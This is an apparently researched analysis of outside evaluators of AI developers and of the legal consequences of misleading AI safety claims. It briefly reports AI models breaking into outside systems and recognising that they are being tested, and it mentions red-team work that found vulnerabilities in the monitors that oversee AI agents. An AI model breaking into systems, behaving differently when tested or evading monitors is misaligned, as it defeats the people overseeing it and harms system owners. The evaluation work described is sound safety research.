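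Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, which is alone in the top tier of the three the company is setting up. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom once the review is finished.

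In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay can matter as much as a redaction to shareholders in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, because they may buy or sell shares before the findings are published.

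| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions in set categories |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More than the lowest tier | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions it may dispute |
| SecureBio, in Anthropic's lowest tier | Material for a narrow review | Its findings, if Anthropic approves |
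| OpenAI's four assessors | Material within an agreed scope | Their findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |

In all four cases the developer chose the evaluator. NDTV reports that experts see this as a threat to independence, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could partly remedy the problem, because it can request an outside review of a risk report, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

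The developers have some reason to be cautious about giving evaluators employee-level access, since secrets can then also leak through the evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Other listed companies have worked with outside evaluators for shorter periods. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of AI agents used inside Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Amazon has also taken part in pilot assessments with METR. Shareholders of these companies can therefore ask why a one-month study should not become a permanent arrangement.

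### Accenture's two roles

The largest sum for outside evaluation so far comes from a developer and a consulting firm. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and its staff will test models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess whether they act as intended.

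Together the two companies would spend about $400 million a year, more than five times the commitments METR raised in six months. That much money could pay for the staff and equipment that nonprofits lack.

Accenture is harder to call independent. It makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on the model. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts a similar mix of roles by barring a company's auditor from selling it many kinds of consulting.

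Accenture's experience is somewhat useful for the work because the company sees how large customers use AI. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them. Much will depend on whether Faculty's evaluators can publish a damaging result without permission from anyone who sells Claude at Accenture or Anthropic.

### METR's study of AI-assisted research

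METR's most important published work at Anthropic shows what an evaluator can learn inside a company and how little of it may reach investors. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study began before the October agreement, and its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, whereas the new agreement limits redactions to set categories.

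The team did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work over 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. It worked from records and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

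Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that that interval accounts for errors in each model's score but not for uncertainty from the choice of models. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

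Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If so, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

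METR gave less weight to employees' ratings of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. But a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster still has to wait for computers to run them, and may not choose better experiments.

### What Anthropic removed

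METR gave Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted evidence included estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, forecasts for future models, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow progress.

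METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding because its view had changed several times as new information arrived. The redacted details matter because a reader who saw them might have reached a different view. The public has only METR's conclusion and its assurance that those details were important to it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the cause of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap for others to go faster". He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis.

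McCandlish's argument is plausible, because faster progress at rival companies is one of the dangers METR worries about. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over those rivals, so outsiders can't tell how many were needed for safety. A government agency or a second evaluator could read the full text and give an opinion on that without publishing any of it. thezvi suggests that Congress ask to see the full text.

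Anthropic also limited the study. It refused a few requests for data, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check might have shown investors whether Anthropic's figure of 6% for one week in July was typical.

One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The same few people are qualified to build and evaluate frontier models, so such offers will probably recur. An evaluator who hopes to work at a developer has a reason to judge it leniently, even if neither the evaluator nor the evaluator's current employer takes the developer's money.

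### How the findings compare with what investors had read

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had greatly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

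A speedup of 1.97 is less than 2, so Anthropic's public statement could have been literally true, but a reader might have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold at twice the old rate of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. With METR's estimate of 1.4, Anthropic would be well short of the threshold, and with 1.9 it would be close enough that a small error could determine whether it had crossed. METR's finding therefore shows investors that the margin was thin, but it does not prove that Anthropic broke its own rule.

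METR's study is consistent with the prospectus's statement that Claude models do more and more of Anthropic's research, and it adds an outside estimate of the pace. It appeared on November 5, ten days after the prospectus became public and 13 days before Anthropic priced its shares, so investors had time to use it. Until then, they had gone almost three months with only the company's description of the August findings. Anthropic had published some newer figures in the meantime. thezvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's study, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

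In an earlier review, METR (2026) was more favorable to Anthropic's conclusion than to its reasoning. The review, from May 2026, examined the section on automated research in the company's February risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought was little help in judging the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions poorly. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, which is close to what METR reported six months later.

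METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low, based on other evidence. An investor could take some comfort from this, because METR had shown that it would criticize the company and had seen non-public information. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had announced the stronger Mythos Preview a month before the review came out, so part of the review's reassurance was already out of date.

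### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether independence changes what auditors report comes from a two-year randomized trial in Gujarat, India. The state required many factories to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which moved about half of 473 factories to a new system.

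Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to wrongly pass a plant.

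The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. So honest reports gave the regulator better information and gave plants a reason to pollute less.

This is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they are chosen, paid and checked. It doesn't show which mattered most, because the researchers changed all three at once. It also doesn't show that METR slants its findings, since METR takes no fees and has publicly criticized Anthropic.

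AI evaluations are harder to check than emissions tests. A technician can put a second probe in a chimney and compare the two readings. No instrument can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, and two honest evaluators may disagree about it after reading the same documents. But much of an evaluator's work is answering smaller factual questions, such as how many of a model's deployments the company monitors. A second team could check a sample of those answers.

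Random assignment would also be difficult because there are so few qualified evaluators. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a lottery might often send it to a company that had already chosen it. A regulator or industry fund could start by choosing evaluators only for the second checks, which would need fewer people and still make it risky to write a flattering report.

### Credit ratings that issuers pay for

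Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until around 1970, they sold their ratings to investors. They then began charging the companies and banks that issue the bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to please the issuers they were rating.

Moody's began charging corporate bond issuers for ratings in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so comparing their ratings can show the effect of the change. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. This doesn't prove that the higher ratings were wrong, but S&P raised its ratings most where it could expect to earn more from issuers.

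The conflict did far more damage in the market for mortgage securities, which bundle many home loans together. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), a panel created by Congress, found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

Credit rating agencies could use judgement to raise a rating. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), bundles of debt divided into safer and riskier slices. A leading agency often allowed a larger share of a CDO to receive the top rating than its own model supported. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. AI evaluators also increasingly rely on judgement, as models become too capable for the tests to measure or recognize that they are being tested.

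Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds were much more reliable in the crisis, although issuers paid for those too. Having issuers pay for ratings seems most dangerous when the product is new and complicated and a few large customers supply most of the rater's business. Frontier AI fits that description quite well. The record of credit ratings therefore gives clearer reason to worry about Accenture, which has commercial ties to Anthropic, than about METR.

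The comparison with credit rating agencies is still relevant to METR in one way. A bank that disliked an agency's opinion could take its next deal to a rival, and a developer that dislikes METR's findings can give better access to a different evaluator next time. After the financial crisis, Congress told the SEC to study a system in which a board would assign rating agencies to some securities. The SEC studied the system but never adopted it, which suggests that it would also be hard to stop AI developers from choosing their own evaluators.

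### Whether six people can audit Anthropic

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks METR's team is far too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that employee-level access will give the team as many documents as an employee gets, and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with them. He expects the team to find real problems in the areas it reaches and miss those elsewhere.

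Anthropic's search for break-ins in July covered 141,006 test runs. Reading all of them at five minutes each would have taken METR's six-person team about a year of full-time work.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but banks get many more examiners. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that about 110 examiners from two federal agencies worked inside JPMorgan Chase. None sat in the offices of the unit whose trades lost the bank about $6 billion that year. Even a large team can miss a disaster if it looks in the wrong place. Bank examiners also have legal authority, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

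A few people inside a company can find things that any number of people outside would miss. METR's study is an example. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only with the scores of unreleased models.

Small teams have also found weaknesses quickly. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, did the same at OpenAI in three weeks. Both exercises required access from inside the company. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

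These successes answer only part of Krell's objection. One person who gets past monitoring once can disprove a claim that it always works. To support a claim that it nearly always works, evaluators must try many kinds of attack on many systems, and repeat the work when the models change. Investors can therefore give more weight to a problem that METR reports than to its failure to find one.

METR could check more if it chose its own targets and wrote its own searches, as Anthropic's staff did to find the break-ins. But it would still need more people as the number of Anthropic's models and agents grows. A quarter of the Accenture plan's $400 million a year would pay for 200 evaluators at $500,000 each, though they would work for a firm that also sells Claude.

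## Whether misleading safety claims are punished

An evaluator's finding that a safety claim was false deters a developer only if someone can then punish the developer for it. Investors have filed more than 50 class actions over AI since the start of 2023, mostly alleging that companies exaggerated what their products could do or earn. But no court or regulator appears to have penalized a frontier developer for a false claim about dangerous capabilities. This is partly because Anthropic's shares had traded for only about two weeks by early December 2026, and partly because the law makes such claims hard to punish.

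### What shareholders have to prove

Most shareholder suits rely on Rule 10b-5. Suppose a listed developer says it tests every model for dangerous capabilities, and a newspaper reveals that the developer skipped the tests on its best-selling model. The shares fall from $100 to $80. Shareholders who bought at $100 must prove that the statement was material and false or misleading, that they relied on it, that the people who made it knew it was false or were reckless, and that the falsehood caused the shareholders' loss.

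Intent is often the hardest part of a securities fraud suit to establish. A 1995 law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, requires shareholders to set out specific facts suggesting intent when they sue. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that these facts must make fraud at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. Shareholders generally have to meet this standard before they can demand the company's emails and test logs, so they depend on leaks, former employees, outside evaluators and the company's own announcements for those facts.

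AI developers will often have a believable innocent explanation for a misleading safety claim. For example, Anthropic did not know for about three months that its models had broken into outside systems, so its managers could not have been hiding the break-ins during that time.

Reliance is easier to show because, under *Basic v. Levinson*, courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements. A shareholder who never read the claim about testing can still be treated as having relied on it, because they bought at the market price. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the claim had no effect on the price.

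Shareholders can recover only the loss that the falsehood caused. If the whole market fell 5% on the day of the newspaper report, the revelation might account for about $15 of the $20 drop. A developer that skipped its tests and was never caught would owe nothing, because its share price would never have fallen over the skipped tests.

Even after a large fall in the share price, a case can fail if shareholders can't show how to calculate the effect of false claims on that price. Shareholders accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety before a panel blew off one of its 737 MAX jets in January 2024. In July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class on the case they had presented, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). They had not explained how to work out how much the alleged falsehoods had inflated Boeing's share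 price on any given day. Shareholders in an AI developer would have to estimate what the company would have been worth if everyone had known about a skipped test, which seems at least as difficult.

Few of these suits reach a jury. Cornerstone Research counts three verdicts in the first half of 2026, after no trials in 2025. Investors won one, against Elon Musk, over statements about fake accounts on Twitter.

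### Suing over a prospectus

Section 11 is more useful to investors than a fraud suit when a company has made an honest mistake. If a prospectus states that the company monitors all use of its models, and managers wrongly believe this, they have a good defense to a fraud suit. The company can still be liable under Section 11, although it does not have to pay for any part of the fall in the share price that had another cause.

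Section 11 limits damages based on the offer price, which for Anthropic was $83. A person who bought at $111.50 when trading opened and later sold at $60 would lose $51.50 a share but could claim at most $23. If that person had instead sold at the next day's closing price of $88.30, they could have claimed nothing.

Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering the prospectus described. This is fairly easy while no other shares are on the market. Once employees and early investors begin selling theirs, a buyer on the exchange usually can't tell whether their shares came from the offering. Buyers also have at most three years from the offering to sue, and a flaw in a model's training might take longer to discover.

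### Boasts, opinions, forecasts and silence

Courts call a boast puffery if it is so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. A company can't commit fraud by calling its culture "world-class", because nobody could prove the claim false.

The law partly protects opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. The company can be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, if the opinion contained a false fact, or if it left out something important about its basis. The Court's example of such an omission was a company that says it believes it is obeying the law without having consulted a lawyer. Investors would most like to rely on a developer's judgement that its models pose "very low" risk, but that judgement is an opinion, so it is among the hardest claims to punish.

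Under the 1995 Act's safe harbor for forecasts, a company is not liable in a private suit if it identified the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if shareholders can't prove that it actually knew the forecast was false. The safe harbor could cover a statement in an annual report such as "We expect our next model to stay within our safety limits."

The safe harbor does not cover initial public offerings, so it does not protect forecasts in Anthropic's or SpaceX's first prospectus. An older doctrine developed by judges gives some protection to forecasts that come with specific warnings. Neither protects a false statement about the present, such as "we monitor every deployment".

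A company is safest saying nothing, because shareholders can't sue under Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission. But the 2024 ruling that settled this, *Macquarie v. Moab*, still lets them sue over half-truths, meaning statements that mislead because of what they leave out. If a developer publishes three good results and hides seven bad ones, shareholders can argue that the three created a false impression. Section 11 is stricter because it also covers leaving out facts that the rules required the company to include.

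### When a risk has already happened

A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as merely possible. In 2018, Google found a flaw that had exposed the private data of Google+ users. It did not tell the public, and its parent company, Alphabet, reported no material changes to its risk factors in its next two quarterly filings. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over those filings, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

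But a company does not always have to disclose that a risk it warns about has already occurred. In May 2026 the federal appeals court in New York dismissed a suit against the clothing retailer Gap, which had warned that it might misjudge demand when it already had. Investors know that clothing retailers sometimes misjudge demand, and Cornerstone Research explains that the court distinguished risks found throughout an industry from "more discrete, context-dependent, or event-driven risks".

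By that reasoning, a developer could probably warn that its chatbot "may give wrong answers" without adding that it already has. It would run a much greater legal risk if it warned that its agents "may gain unauthorized access" to other companies' computers after they had done so. Most cases will fall between these two. For example, investors know that people sometimes get around a chatbot's safeguards, but they may not know that a particular group did so for months.

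### Three invented claims

The following three sentences are invented, but developers make similar claims.

A court would probably call the statement "Safety is our priority" puffery, but the context can change that. Massey Energy, which owned the mine where 29 people died in 2010, had told investors that it put safety first and had also published injury rates that shareholders said were false. A judge let their suit go ahead in 2012, and the company that had bought Massey settled it for $265 million. An AI developer would similarly take more legal risk if it published a safety figure alongside the slogan.

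A company that says "We test every model before release" is making a statement of fact, and its records can prove it wrong. If engineers retrained two models after testing them, the company could argue that it had still tested each "model", though not the final version. A court would ask what a reasonable investor would have understood the sentence to mean. In a fraud suit, shareholders would also have to show that the people responsible for the sentence knew about the retraining. They would not have to show this if the sentence appeared in a prospectus.

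The statement "Our tests found no dangerous capability" could be literally true and still mislead. The word "dangerous" makes it partly an opinion, so shareholders who sued would look for what the company left out about the basis for that opinion. They would have a reasonable case if staff knew that the model had recognized most of the tests, or if the company had recently loosened its definition of "dangerous" without disclosing the change. Their case would be much weaker if the company had explained both in its system card.

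The second sentence is the most useful to investors but also the easiest to attack in court. A cautious lawyer might therefore replace it with the first, and investors would learn less.

### What investors have sued over

Cornerstone counted seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. All 15 of the 2026 suits alleged fraud, and only one also included a Section 11 claim.

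Many of the suits allege AI washing, which means overstating how much AI a company has or what that AI can do. Mondaq describes one complaint alleging that a company rebranded itself as an AI business while low-paid remote workers did tasks it attributed to AI. Another alleges that a lender's models judged risk less accurately than the lender claimed.

The Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) lists other suits, which claim that Microsoft hid that its move into AI was hurting its finances, that Oracle misled investors about its AI spending, and that Apple promoted a smarter Siri before it had a working version. If the plaintiffs are right, investors overpaid for the shares, but none of these suits is about whether a model might cause a catastrophe.

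The lawsuits closest to safety claims have involved other kinds of products. Evolv Technologies sells AI scanners that look for weapons at the entrances to schools and stadiums. Investors alleged that it had overstated how well the scanners worked and recorded revenue improperly. In April 2026 the company asked a court to approve a $15 million settlement. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a complaint that Tesla had overstated the safety of its driver-assistance technology.

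Courts have dismissed many of the AI suits they have decided. UiPath, GitLab and iLearning won final dismissals in 2026. In a suit against C3.ai, a court threw out the fraud claims and kept only a narrow claim about the company's IPO documents, which is consistent with the lower burden of proof for claims about a prospectus. But The Legal 500 cautions that courts have resolved too few AI cases to show whether such cases are easier or harder to win than other securities suits. The largest AI suits are still at an early stage, and settlements from the 2025 and 2026 suits will probably come in 2027 or later.

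A settlement also punishes the company less than the amount suggests, because insurers often pay much of it. The company pays the rest, so current shareholders bear the cost of compensating earlier buyers, and an investor in both groups partly pays their own compensation.

### The SEC's cases

The SEC does not have to prove that investors relied on a false claim or lost money, and it can bring some charges for mere negligence. It brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September, according to The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). In two of them, the SEC alleges that supposed trading platforms stole people's money. It says one advertised trading signals with 98% accuracy but made no trades, and the other rented out trading bots that did not exist. In the third, the SEC accused the startup GenesisAI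 of inventing a customer waitlist. Its former chief executive agreed to pay penalties and other sums without a trial. None of the three cases was about safety or involved a frontier developer.

The SEC has punished a false safety claim outside AI. After the first of two fatal 737 MAX crashes, Boeing assured the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, although its own review had found a safety problem it needed to fix. In 2022 the company paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying them. The SEC had internal documents that contradicted the public statement, and two crashes had shown the danger. If an AI developer made a false safety claim, the SEC might not have evidence like the crashes until it was too late to prevent the harm.

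### The case against SolarWinds

The closest precedent for a claim in a system card comes from cybersecurity. SolarWinds makes software that companies and governments use to manage their networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in one of its products. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

The SEC challenged statements in SolarWinds' prospectus, annual reports, press releases and blog posts, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024) explains. The SEC also challenged a "Security Statement" on the company's website, written mainly for customers, in which SolarWinds said it enforced strong passwords and restricted access to sensitive systems. The SEC alleged that the company and Brown knew this was false.

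In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the case. He treated the press releases and blog posts as puffery and found the risk disclosures adequate. He also rejected the SEC's argument that poor cybersecurity broke the law on internal accounting controls. By the same logic, that law would not cover an AI developer's safety controls.

But the judge allowed the fraud claim over the Security Statement to continue, because investors could also read the website and what it said about passwords and access was specific enough to be false. The same reasoning could apply to a system card that describes tests the developer never ran.

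The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed in principle to settle the case. On November 20 the SEC instead dropped the whole case with prejudice, so it can't bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says that the agency acted "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the SEC did not explain in the court filing what had changed since July.

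No court therefore decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. Other judges may follow the 2024 ruling but don't have to. Shareholders had already settled their own suit against SolarWinds for $26 million, so a specific technical claim on a website did cost the company something. The ruling suggests that an AI developer's false system card could be fraud, but the SEC might not pursue it, since it dropped this case.

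### States, consumer protection and California's law

Other authorities can act without showing that any investor lost money.

| Route | Who can use it | Must they prove intent? | What the company may face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud suit under Rule 10b-5 | Shareholders | Yes, or recklessness | Damages for their losses |
| Prospectus suit under Section 11 | Buyers of shares from the offering | No | Damages based on the offer price |
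| State consumer-protection suit | State attorneys general | Usually not | Penalties and court orders |
| Federal deception case | Federal Trade Commission | No | Usually an order first, then penalties for breaking it |
| California's frontier AI law | California's attorney general | No, but statements that are honest and reasonable are exempt | Up to $1 million per violation |

Eight states sued OpenAI separately on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that ChatGPT harmed children and other vulnerable users, and that OpenAI misled people into believing it tested the chatbot adequately, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that they want penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims.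 Arkansas also wants to restrict tests of advanced AI until OpenAI adds safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. The states have yet to prove their allegations. OpenAI has defended its safeguards and says it will keep improving them.

California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on November 16. The state alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It also alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and said that it is strengthening its controls.

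State suits can cost companies far more than securities suits. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. That is more than 300 times the $56.4 million average for securities class action settlements in the first half of the year. However, the Meta case was about much more than false statements. Any penalties would go to the states, and if the company is listed, its shareholders bear the cost.

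The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands reportedly cover marketing materials as well as incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency has not said whether it has found any violation.

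The FTC requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, as Brinsa explains, and this standard would suit safety claims well. A developer that told customers its agents run in isolated environments would need evidence of this when it made the claim. It could not defend itself just by saying that nobody had told it otherwise. The FTC also plans to request information from METR, so an evaluator's unpublished findings could become evidence against a developer.

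California's frontier AI law is the only one of these routes written for claims about catastrophic risk. It bans materially false or misleading statements but exempts those that were both reasonable and made in good faith, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), so a misleading claim made in good faith can still break the law if it was unreasonable. Shareholders can't sue under the law, and a fall in share value doesn't count towards the $1 billion of damage that can qualify a risk as catastrophic.

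The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a large developer. If a false claim added $40 billion to a company's value, the state would have to prove at least 40,000 violations to take that much away. An official finding of dishonesty might hurt the company more than the penalty, because it could drive away customers and give shareholders evidence for their own suit.

The same penalty applies if a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. The state can therefore enforce some promises about future conduct even where the safe harbor would block a shareholder suit. A developer may still loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the penalty gives it a reason to promise less as well as to keep its promises.

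## Whether investors use what they are told

Even an honest, audited safety claim does little for investors who never read it or can't act on it. Retail investors, who invest their own money, learn about companies in different ways from institutions such as pension funds and asset managers. Institutions also have more ways to press a company for change, although founders can outvote them at several AI developers.

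### What retail investors read

Few people open company filings. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) used server logs from the SEC's public database to show that investors requested the average company's 10-K only about 28 times immediately after it appeared. Anthropic's prospectus surely had many more readers. But its risk section alone takes almost five hours to read, so most buyers probably knew the prospectus only from news stories, brokers' apps or social media.

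News about danger doesn't necessarily put buyers off. *All That Glitters* (Barber and Odean, 2008) found that individual investors tend to be net buyers of shares in the news. They can choose from thousands of shares when they buy but mostly sell shares they already own, so publicity attracts more buyers than sellers. Headlines about human extinction may therefore have increased demand for Anthropic's shares, though this is only a guess.

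Professionals overlook things in long filings too. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared companies' reports with their own earlier ones. Most companies repeated much of the old text, and those that changed it tended to do worse afterward. Share prices hardly reacted when the changed reports came out. An investor who bought the companies that kept their wording and bet against those that changed it could have earned up to 1.9% a month more than the risk justified. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Investors seem to miss changes like Meta's edit from "may introduce" to "have introduced" weaknesses.

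Investors respond more to risk disclosures that give specific details. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how often companies' risk factors included names, dates, amounts and other specifics. Share prices moved more when the filings were more specific. This supports the case for requiring companies to disclose particular facts, as does the hidden-quality experiment, in which people made good use of a simple accuracy score.

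A retail investor who does find a worrying passage can sell the shares, avoid buying them or vote at the annual meeting. Most don't vote. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2022) found that retail investors voted about 32% of the shares they owned.

### What the demand for Anthropic's shares shows

Anthropic expected to sell up to 20% of its IPO shares to retail investors, compared with a typical 5% to 10%, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Is Reserving Up to 20% of Its IPO for Retail Investors* (2026). That was up to 165 million of the 825 million shares then planned. Brokers competed for them, and in NDTV Profit's *Robinhood In 'Food Fight' For Anthropic IPO Retail Allocation*, Robinhood's finance chief argued that companies should consider large retail allocations because individuals make up 20% to 25% of the stock market. Vanda Research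 forecast about $250 million of net retail buying on the first day of trading, more than twice SpaceX's record of $118 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO country-wise broker list across markets*.

Asianet Newsable reports that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, and that bankers told them existing backers would get priority. Orders like these can exaggerate demand, because a fund that wants 1,000 shares and expects to receive a seventh of its order has a reason to ask for 7,000.

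The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83. Investors may have studied the safety sections and found them reassuring, but they could equally have skipped those sections and looked at third-quarter revenue, which was 47% higher than in the second quarter. The rise is therefore poor evidence that anyone weighed the safety information.

A long list of warnings may even make a first-day jump more likely. *IPO First-Day Returns, Offer Price Revisions, Volatility, and Form S-1 Language* (Loughran and McDonald, 2013) found that shares rose more on the first day when the prospectus used more words expressing uncertainty. One explanation is that such companies are harder to value, so underwriters set a lower offer price to attract buyers. Part of the first-day gain would then compensate buyers for risks that nobody could measure.

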